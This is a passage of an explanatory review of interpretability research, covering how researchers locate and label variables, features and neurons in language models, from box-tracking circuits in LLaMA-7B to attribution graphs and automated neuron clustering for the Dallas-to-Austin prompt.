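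Researchers could test these explanations by applying Mahale's range of settings to the copying task and keeping only circuits that reach the same edge-level accuracy under one common ablation. If the remaining circuits used the same heads and transferred to each other's prompts, the names task would be the more likely source of the disagreement. If they still differed as much as Mahale's, the more likely source would be the choice of settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues' interchange test could also show whether prompt variants with poor transfer share internal representations. The same group recommends running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. That would stop researchers from labelling edges that only one search selected, but an edge can also recur because every run used the same settings.

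## Tracking what is in each box: locating variables inside components

The interchange test in the copying study moved a whole residual stream, with all the information in it, from one run to another. To label a component by what it carries, researchers need to know which piece of that information changed the answer. In one task they have used for this, each prompt gives the locations of some objects, as in "The apple is in box C, the cat is in box D", and ends with "Box C contains the". The model should answer "apple".

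### Four groups of heads in LLaMA-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied this task in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each prompt has seven boxes, each labelled with a random letter. The list names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't just look for an earlier copy of the question's wording. LLaMA-7B answered correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing among the seven objects.

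The researchers found the circuit by path patching, working backwards from the output as Wang and colleagues had done for the names task. The comparison prompts had different objects, box labels and questions. This search gave 90 heads, and a minimality test reduced them to 72. When they replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the model still answered correctly 66 per cent of the time. They left the MLPs in place and did not label them, because they were mainly interested in how information moves between words.

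| Group | Heads | Where the heads act | Role label |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | Earlier mention of the box in question | Structure Reader |
| C | 20 | The box's letter in the question | Position Detector |
| B | 7 | Last word | Position Transmitter |
| A | 40 | Last word | Value Fetcher |

Information passes through the groups in the order the table lists them. Group D collects information about its own part of the list, Group C copies this to the box's letter in the question, and Group B moves it to the last word, where it determines which object the Group A heads attend to. The total of 72 counts a head once for each position where it matters. Head 11.23 belongs to groups B, C and D, so a role label in this circuit describes a head at one position and may not hold at another.

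### Prompt pairs that tell variables apart

Path patching showed which heads pass information to which, but not whether that information was the object, the box's letter or the object's place in the list, because all three differed in the comparison prompts. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of prompts for which each possibility predicts a different answer.

In a shortened example, the original prompt has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, followed by a question about Box X. The alternate prompt has a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The researchers patch the outputs of some heads from the alternate run into the original run.

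| Variable | Box in the alternate question | Answer if the heads carry this variable |
|---|---|---|
| Object | B | "cup", the alternate prompt's own answer |
| Label | Y | "pot", the object in the original's Box Y |
| Position | C | "cross", third in the original as "computer" is in the alternate |

The position test is especially informative because "cross" is the wrong answer to both prompts. If the heads carried nothing relevant, the answer would stay "document", and if they carried the object itself, it would change to "computer".

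Prakash and colleagues chose the heads with a method called desiderata-based component masking. For each group and variable, it learns which heads to patch together to make the predicted answer as likely as possible, with a penalty that keeps the selection small. This can find a variable that several heads carry jointly. The researchers then tested the selected heads on 500 new examples.

The method selected all 40 heads in Group A for the object. It selected 5 of the 7 heads in Group B and 14 of the 20 in Group C for position. Interventions that could have favoured a different variable therefore support the labels of these three groups. Group D responded to none of the tests, so Prakash and colleagues named it after its attention pattern. Its heads mostly attend to words in their own part of the list, and the label "Structure Reader" describes little more than that. Ablating Group D in the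 full model lowered accuracy only from 66 to 58 per cent, while ablating Group C lowered it to 4 per cent. AI agents have since raised doubts about some of these labels.

The researchers also changed the wording of the alternate prompts to test what "position" means here. With extra text at the start or end, or with different commas, patching Group B's position heads gave the predicted answer 34 to 38 per cent of the time. This fell to 25 per cent with an extra box at the start of the list, 18 per cent when the list said that an object was "not in" its box, and 16 per cent when it named the box before the object. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model counts the object-box pairings from the start and also keeps track of what the pairing means. The result with the extra box fits this, since an added box would shift the count by one, but they say the question needs more work.

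Prakash and colleagues repeated the tests on versions of LLaMA-7B with further training. Two versions trained on arithmetic answered correctly 82 per cent of the time, and the original circuit alone reached 72 and 73 per cent in them. The groups kept their roles. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from either version into LLaMA-7B was enough to give it the same accuracy as that version. When they searched the two arithmetic models again, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each. They describe these circuits as roughly supersets of the original, but each has only 54 of the original 72 heads in the same groups, so the roles seem more stable than the set of heads that fill them.

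### Checking an algorithm one variable at a time

The position test is an example of a more general method called causal abstraction. Researchers write a small algorithm with named variables, propose where the network keeps each variable, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect in both. For the boxes, the algorithm could be:

1. position = the place in the list of the box in the question
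2. answer = the object at that place

The check needs two inputs, called the base and the source. An interchange intervention runs the base but gives one variable the value it has on the source. Suppose the base is the prompt about the document, the pot and the cross, and the source asks about the third box in its own list. In the algorithm, this changes position from 1 to 3, and the second step now returns "cross". In the network, the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the position from the source run into the base run. If the network also answers "cross", the two agree. The score over many such pairs is

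interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs tested

An interchange intervention should change the model's answer to a particular word predicted by the proposed algorithm. If the answer matches the prediction on 400 of 500 input pairs, the accuracy is 80 per cent. Causal scrubbing instead swaps in activations that should leave the result unchanged. Having to match a particular word makes a lucky match less likely, but Méloux and colleagues found in small networks that a perfect score doesn't prove that only one algorithm fits.

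### Searching for the direction that holds a variable

So far the unit of exchange has been a whole head. A network can also spread a variable over many neurons, each of which helps to store other variables too, so that no set of whole neurons holds it alone. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, looks for the variable in combinations of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it. The steps are:

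1. Run the base and the source, and save the activation vector at one chosen place in the network.
2. Rotate both vectors, which describes them with a new set of axes.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish.
5. Compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction, adjust the rotation by gradient descent, and repeat.

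As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) stresses, the network and the algorithm stay fixed and only the alignment between them changes. When k is 1, the search is for a single direction v of length 1, and the swap amounts to

new activation = b + (v·s − v·b) v

where b and s are the base and source vectors. The researcher normally has to choose k by trial and error. A variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it during training.

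In its first tests, DAS found perfect alignments with two variables, one for whether two things are equal and one for whether one word entails another. Closer inspection showed that, unlike the equality variable, the entailment variable broke down into representations of which words were present, a simpler description that the perfect score had not revealed.

### Patches that use a dormant route

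DAS searches directly for patches that change the answer in the desired way, and it may find one that works for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how. For a patch along a direction to work, the activations along it must differ between the two prompts, and changing them must be able to affect the output. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts:

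- a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but which later layers ignore
- a dormant part, which could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts

Their toy network copies a number x from input to output. It has three hidden units, with h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Normally x reaches the output only through h₃. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

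| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two inputs differ along the combined direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch moves the activation along the whole direction, adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The 2 added to h₂ counts double in the output, which rises from 1 to 5. Judged by the output alone, this patch is as good as the one that uses h₃.

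An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues examined the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers and had seemed to contribute little to the names task. They used DAS to find a direction for whether the recipient's name comes first or second, once in the MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. They scored each patch by the share of the logit difference it removed. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

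| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so this kind of success doesn't have to depend on anything the MLP has learned.

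In the residual stream, the effect survives when the researchers remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the Name Movers' queries. They used this test because every direction there is connected to at least one later component. They also found that the S-Inhibition heads write to this direction, and that it closely resembles the one that most shifts the Name Movers' attention between the names. The two have a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical and random directions would score about 0.03. This is stronger evidence than the patch alone, because it identifies components that write the variable and components that read it. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking in the residual stream, which earlier components can't bypass, and running further checks like these.

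### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They expect genuine representations to have disconnected parts too, because activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. To show this, they applied the test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch produced an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction failed the test.

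This result depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. The removal shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues used the shortened version. Makelov and colleagues' software restores it to length 1, which brings the output back to 5. But the suspect combination of h₁ and h₂ then also gives 5, because when a network has a single output, only one direction affects that output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. In the MLP of GPT-2 Small, 768 dimensions affect the output, so the problem doesn't arise in the same way.

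Wu and colleagues also object to scoring a patch by how much of the logit difference it removes, because it can remove half merely by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream direction. They regard 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, since their own study of a model called Alpaca had reached about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference matters even if it can't change the answer on its own.

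Another criticism is that, in an experiment on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, which is a trivial algorithm, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the names experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

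The two groups disagree more about terms than about GPT-2 Small. Both found the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither would say the MLP stores it. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

Wu and colleagues' experiments complicate the labels of the S-Inhibition heads. Removing head 8.6 or 8.10 from the set of layer 8 heads reduced alignment the most, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' account. But no single head in the layer scored above about 0 per cent, and these two together scored less than 20 per cent. The label "carries the position signal" therefore seems to describe the heads' combined output better than it describes either head alone.

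### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, so it assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions. Causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map between activations and variables is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that some activation in each layer can produce every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that produces it, so the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

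Sutter and colleagues also tried this on the names task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, it rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability. However, the flexible map scored poorly on test prompts with names absent from its training data. The perfect map that the theorem guarantees may therefore not work on new inputs.

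Testing on new names or new kinds of prompt is therefore one answer to the problem. Another is to use only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does, citing this result. A linear search will miss any variable that is stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no such variable was then known in a pretrained large language model, though there were examples in small networks. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes other safeguards, such as giving each variable a separate part of the system and changing several variables at once, but says that they only reduce the problem.

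This trade-off affects how to interpret results from the second track of the MIB benchmark, which tests methods for locating variables. Researchers submit a place in the model and a way of splitting the activation there into features, which the benchmark tests by intervening on them. In the original results from Mueller and colleagues, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without specifying a variable to look for, did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that non-linear methods later improved the scores substantially. The score alone doesn't show whether these methods found variables that linear methods miss or whether their flexibility produced some of the match.

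Even a linear map can support a false algorithm, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features*. Suppose an ordinary English model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and a neuron is added that records whether the subject is male or female. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still combine the neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Patching this combination from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model made its verbs agree with gender.

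This resembles Makelov and colleagues' decomposition, but the direction that changes the output is one the model uses all the time, and the two directions concern different concepts. Real models don't have the added neuron, but they have directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task. Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A label can therefore be wrong even when interchange accuracy is high, although Wu and colleagues had treated high accuracy as the mark of a real finding. This makes it more important to have evidence about which components write and read a direction.

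### From boxes to beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, later used these methods to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters in a story believe. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They propose that the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. To answer, it uses the marks for the character and container in the question to find the right drink's mark, then uses that mark to retrieve the drink's name. They call each retrieval a lookback.

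To test the second retrieval, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a run on a source story into a run on the original story, one layer at a time. In the original story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the answer is "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses different drinks, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. Copying at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. After layer 56, the answer became "tea". The last token therefore carries a pointer to the first drink in the earlier layers, and the drink's name in the later ones. The experiment used 80 story pairs that the model answered correctly, and copying at the late layers produced the source story's answer in all 80.

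This two-step process resembles the box circuit, where Position Transmitters determine what the Value Fetchers retrieve. In both studies the pointer is mainly a place in an order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that this account becomes inadequate as the list grows, and adds two other ways of retrieving an item. In the box task, a lexical mechanism would look for whatever goes with the letter C, and a reflexive mechanism would use a pointer that comes from the object and leads back to it. If a model combines all three, "position" only partly describes what the heads carry, which might help explain why tests of what "position" means gave mixed results.

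Later studies also cast doubt on whether these components are specific to belief. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), the model stores what a character believes and what is true in the same place, and a separate signal selects which to report. A direct statement of what someone believes reaches that place without any lookback. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether the same mechanism handles other cases in which a representation differs from the world, such as an outdated photograph or the stored state of a computer program. Directions found on these cases shifted the model's answers about beliefs 75 to 111 per cent as much as directions found on belief stories. The wider evidence fits the label "tracks where a representation and the world differ" better than "tracks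 false beliefs", which a researcher who had used only stories about people might have chosen.

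## From Dallas to Austin: naming features and neurons

A language model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may first identify Texas as the state and then retrieve its capital. It may instead produce "Austin" directly from a learned association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". To tell which, researchers have to find a representation of Texas inside the model, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and show that the answer depends on it. This prompt has become a standard test for methods that label parts of a model much smaller than attention heads.

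### Why researchers moved to smaller parts

Attention heads and MLPs do unrelated jobs on different texts, and sometimes on the same text. Head 11.23 in LLaMA-7B belonged to three groups in the box circuit, so it needed three labels. Neurons are smaller, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Features are an attempt to undo this. The network that finds them rewrites the model's activations as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at once. These directions tend to be easier to label than neurons.

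Marks and colleagues tested the labels in their sparse feature circuits by using them to correct a biased classifier. They trained the classifier on a language model's activations to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers found the features that its decisions depended on, and a person looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged whether it was related to the profession. They then ablated the features judged irrelevant and tested the classifier on biographies in which gender no longer matched profession. It relied far less on gender than before and identified the profession more accurately.

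If the labels had been badly wrong, removing those features would probably not have helped. But each label only had to be good enough for deciding whether to remove the feature. A feature for women's first names could have been labeled "female pronouns" with the same result.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method from Anthropic for drawing the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. The result is called an attribution graph. They build it as follows:

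1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. This gives a replacement model, in which features do the work of neurons.
3. Run the original model on the prompt. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalization steps at the values they take in this run. Wherever the transcoder's imitation is inexact, add an error node that supplies the difference.
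4. Calculate how much each feature, input token and error node contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role on this prompt into supernodes, and name them.
7. Change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In symbols, the transcoder computes

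a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output. E and D are the transcoder's learned weights. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes inaccurate imitation and having many features active at once.

Freezing attention and normalization in step 3 makes the arithmetic of step 4 simple. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

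contribution(s → t) = a_s × w_s→t

where w is a fixed weight for this prompt, and the contributions add up to t's total input. To use invented numbers, suppose that a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature (an activation of 6 times a weight of 0.5), 1 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 3.5. The graph then predicts that halving the "Dallas" feature will reduce this to 2.

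The error nodes are necessary because the imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues used their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model without error nodes, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. They had left out easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80 per cent confident. Adding error nodes makes the output match exactly, but these nodes have no inputs, so the graph cannot show where their values came from. An exact match on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, which may give wrong values further away.

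Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain, so the researchers group related nodes into "supernodes". In one of their examples, the model has to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters on this prompt, so the researchers group them. The label on a supernode therefore describes its role on one prompt. Some features in a supernode for Michael Jordan also respond to unrelated things, and one is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan.

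Ameisen and colleagues did this grouping by hand. They tried several kinds of automatic clustering, but none produced all the groups they needed. They also generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones.

### Swapping Texas for California

In a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the prompt about Dallas activates features for Texas, which support features that promote "Austin". A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tested the "Texas" label with a swap. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features collected from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

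This is better evidence than a simple ablation. If the Texas features only promoted the word "Austin", suppressing them would make "Austin" less likely, but there would be no reason to expect the California features to produce "Sacramento". The result suggests that later parts of the model use these features to identify the state whose capital is needed. It doesn't rule out a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" alongside this route.

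Interventions on the addition problem 36 + 59 gave more mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into such patterns.

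Their interventions also somewhat favoured the graphs. They usually set a feature to the negative of its normal value, which is a stronger change than removing it. In the acronym example, for each supernode they chose the range of layers where suppression affected the answer most. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, as they are in the graph. Under these conditions, the effects were generally in the direction the graphs predicted, with some deviations. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers at five organizations have since replicated and extended the method.

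### Tracing attention as well

Because the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph can show that information about Texas reached the end of the prompt but not why the model moved it there. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which their method leaves out.

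A feature-level account of attention is possible because the queries and keys that a head matches are both built from features. Apart from scaling and error terms, the score that position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = Σ a_s a_t (W_Q d_s) · (W_K d_t)

The sum covers every pair of a feature s active at i and a feature t active at j, and d is the direction that each feature writes. A large positive term means that the pair draws the head's attention to that position, and a negative term means that it keeps attention away. July 2025 work listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* traces attention through such interactions. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to multiple-choice questions that a model got wrong. They found feature interactions that lowered the model's attention to the right answer, and steering a single feature largely restored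 the model's accuracy. They describe the result as preliminary.

The list also includes a toy model of "mechanistic unfaithfulness", in which the second network reproduces the original's outputs but computes them differently. Better tracing of attention wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from replacing the model's own parts.

### Graphs made of neurons

Researchers can avoid using an imitation of the model by taking the model's own neurons as nodes, and the resulting graphs need no error nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits of MLP neurons can be about as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. For the Dallas prompt in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found much the same two steps as Anthropic had, from city to state and from state to capital.

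The method scores each neuron by

score = m × ∂T/∂m

where m is the neuron's activation and T is the sum of the model's five highest logits. In later experiments the same researchers kept neurons whose score exceeded 0.5 per cent of T. Ordinary gradients would make such scores unreliable, for the reasons that affected edge attribution patching, so the method changes how it calculates them. It treats each non-linear step as multiplication by a constant, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values. Without the halving, a product u × v would be counted twice, because activation times gradient gives uv for u and uv again for v. The method also ignores effects that pass through queries and keys, so it has the same blind spot for attention as Anthropic's graphs.

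In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata goes further and argues that most neurons in current models are understandable as they are. Even if that is right, somebody still has to group the neurons in a graph and say what each group does. Fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

### Clustering neurons by causes and effects

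In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for neurons, from tracing the graph to writing the labels. People normally label a unit using the text around its strongest activations and the tokens it directly promotes. The researchers began by questioning this evidence, because a neuron may respond to something much earlier in the text or affect a token much later. When they examined 128 neurons per layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. For the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time.

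They therefore describe each neuron by an attribution profile with two parts:

input attribution of token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to logit j = m × ∂(logit j)/∂m

Here x_i is the vector of the i-th input token. The input attributions show which words in the prompt drive the neuron, and the output contributions show which answers it makes more or less likely. For example, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and raise the logits of both "Austin" and "Texas".

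To decide which neurons belong together, Arora and colleagues compare the profiles of every pair. Let a be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input attributions on a prompt, and b the cosine similarity of their output contributions, with negative values set to 0. The combined similarity is

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

which they average over all the prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the similarity is 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average. If the neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, b is 0 and so is the similarity. This keeps a neuron that promotes "Austin" apart from one that opposes it, even if "Dallas" activates both. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then divides the neurons into a number of clusters that the researchers choose.

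With 64 clusters, essentially no two neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every output. When the researchers used k-means, a common clustering method, 10.3 per cent of pairs did. But the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items resemble their own cluster much more than the nearest other one, was only 0.19. Many neurons could presumably have gone into a neighbouring cluster, and a different number of clusters would have produced different labels.

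### Scoring a description by what it predicts

ADAG labels each cluster with a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons. One language model, the explainer, receives the data and writes a description. Another, the simulator, receives only the description and the texts, and predicts the data. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Arora and colleagues do this twice for each cluster. For the inputs, the simulator predicts how much each token in the prompt drives the cluster. For the outputs, it predicts how much the cluster raises or lowers the logit of each candidate answer.

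They compared the procedure with an expert who had the same information. Both described eight supernodes that researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas prompt. Here are the means and some of the individual scores:

| Supernode | Inputs, ADAG | Inputs, expert | Outputs, ADAG | Outputs, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
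| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The language model was about as good as the expert at describing inputs and considerably better at describing outputs. However, Arora and colleagues chose the best of its 20 attempts using the same scores that they report. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was also both the explainer and the simulator, and it may interpret its own wording more accurately than a person's. The comparison shows that automated descriptions can compete with an expert's on this measure, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

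Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding version of the same idea in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the whole activation from the description.

### Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster

Arora and colleagues then ran ADAG on the full set of questions about state capitals and tested the resulting clusters by setting their neurons to zero. Before any neurons were set to zero, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent on the Dallas prompt.

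| Cluster removed | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, with 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

Removing most of the other clusters had little effect on the top answers. The change to "Texas" is the most informative result, because we would expect it if the model had identified the state but could no longer look up its capital. The small rise in the last row is consistent with a cluster that suppresses southern capitals.

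The result for the "Dallas Texas" cluster is less clear. "Austin" remained the most likely answer, so either other clusters also carry information about Texas or the model can reach the answer without it. The rise of "Oklahoma", a neighbouring state, suggests that the model retained some information about the region. Removing a whole cluster also doesn't show how much of it the answer needs. Researchers can find that out only by removing parts of the cluster.

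### Letting a language model do the grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method that relies on a language model, GPT-5 mini, rather than a mathematical comparison of neurons. For each feature, the model reads five texts that activate it, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or drops groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features.

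They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, using 100 two-step questions about capitals. Half the questions had a US state as the intermediate step and half had a country. The annotator produced a group for the right state or country on 97 of them. On two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the annotator had missed, and on the third it contained none. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely, including on prompts the model had originally got wrong. This supports the labels, since a group that represents the right state or country should help the model find the right capital.

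Patel and colleagues also compared their automated groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. A language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time for the human groups and 80.8 to 83.1 per cent for automated groups of similar size. When it had to pick out texts that activate the group's features, it scored about 82 per cent for both kinds of group.

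The automated groups' higher score on the test with feature descriptions doesn't necessarily mean they are better. The annotator grouped features by the wording of their descriptions, and groups with similar descriptions score higher on the test. A person may group features because they do the same thing on one prompt, as with words that start with D. Such a group would look incoherent to a judge who saw only general descriptions.

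This weakness was clear on arithmetic prompts, where Patel and colleagues found that their labels were too coarse to capture the structure other researchers had already found. For 36 + 59, for example, Ameisen and colleagues distinguish features for numbers ending in 6, numbers around 30, the combination of a 6 and a 9 as final digits, and sums close to 92. They saw these differences by plotting each feature's activity over all the two-digit addition problems. Patel and colleagues' annotator had only five passages of ordinary text per feature, and no information about the feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections to other features.

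When annotating graphs takes little effort, researchers can look for circuits that nobody had thought to study. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and examined the top ten themselves. In one of the two that stood out, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model under study predicted "Fork" as the next word. Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and one of the model's continuations was "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North" after "follow the" may be enough to activate the river features, and they didn't test which features caused the model to predict "Fork". They describe their graphs as a source of hypotheses.

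### Labelling features with probe prompts

A feature's activity on a single prompt is often ambiguous. On the Dallas prompt, a feature that is most active at "is" might detect that word or prepare the model to say what comes next. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, resolve this ambiguity by measuring each feature's activity on four or five related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". One feature was most active at "is", "the" and "as" on different prompts, but always just before the word "capital", so they labelled it "Say (capital)".

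A language model writes the probe prompts, but fixed rules assign the labels. If a feature is most active on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of the prompts, the rules label it a detector for that word. If it is most active on function words such as "is", the rules search within seven tokens for the content word it seems to promote. Other rules cover features that respond to a family of related words or to no word in particular. Anyone can check why a feature received its label. However, Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by trial and error and didn't measure how much the results depend on them.

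For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. About 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through these supernodes, compared with 30 per cent for a human annotation, which grouped 21 features into five supernodes. Much of that difference may be due to the number of features.

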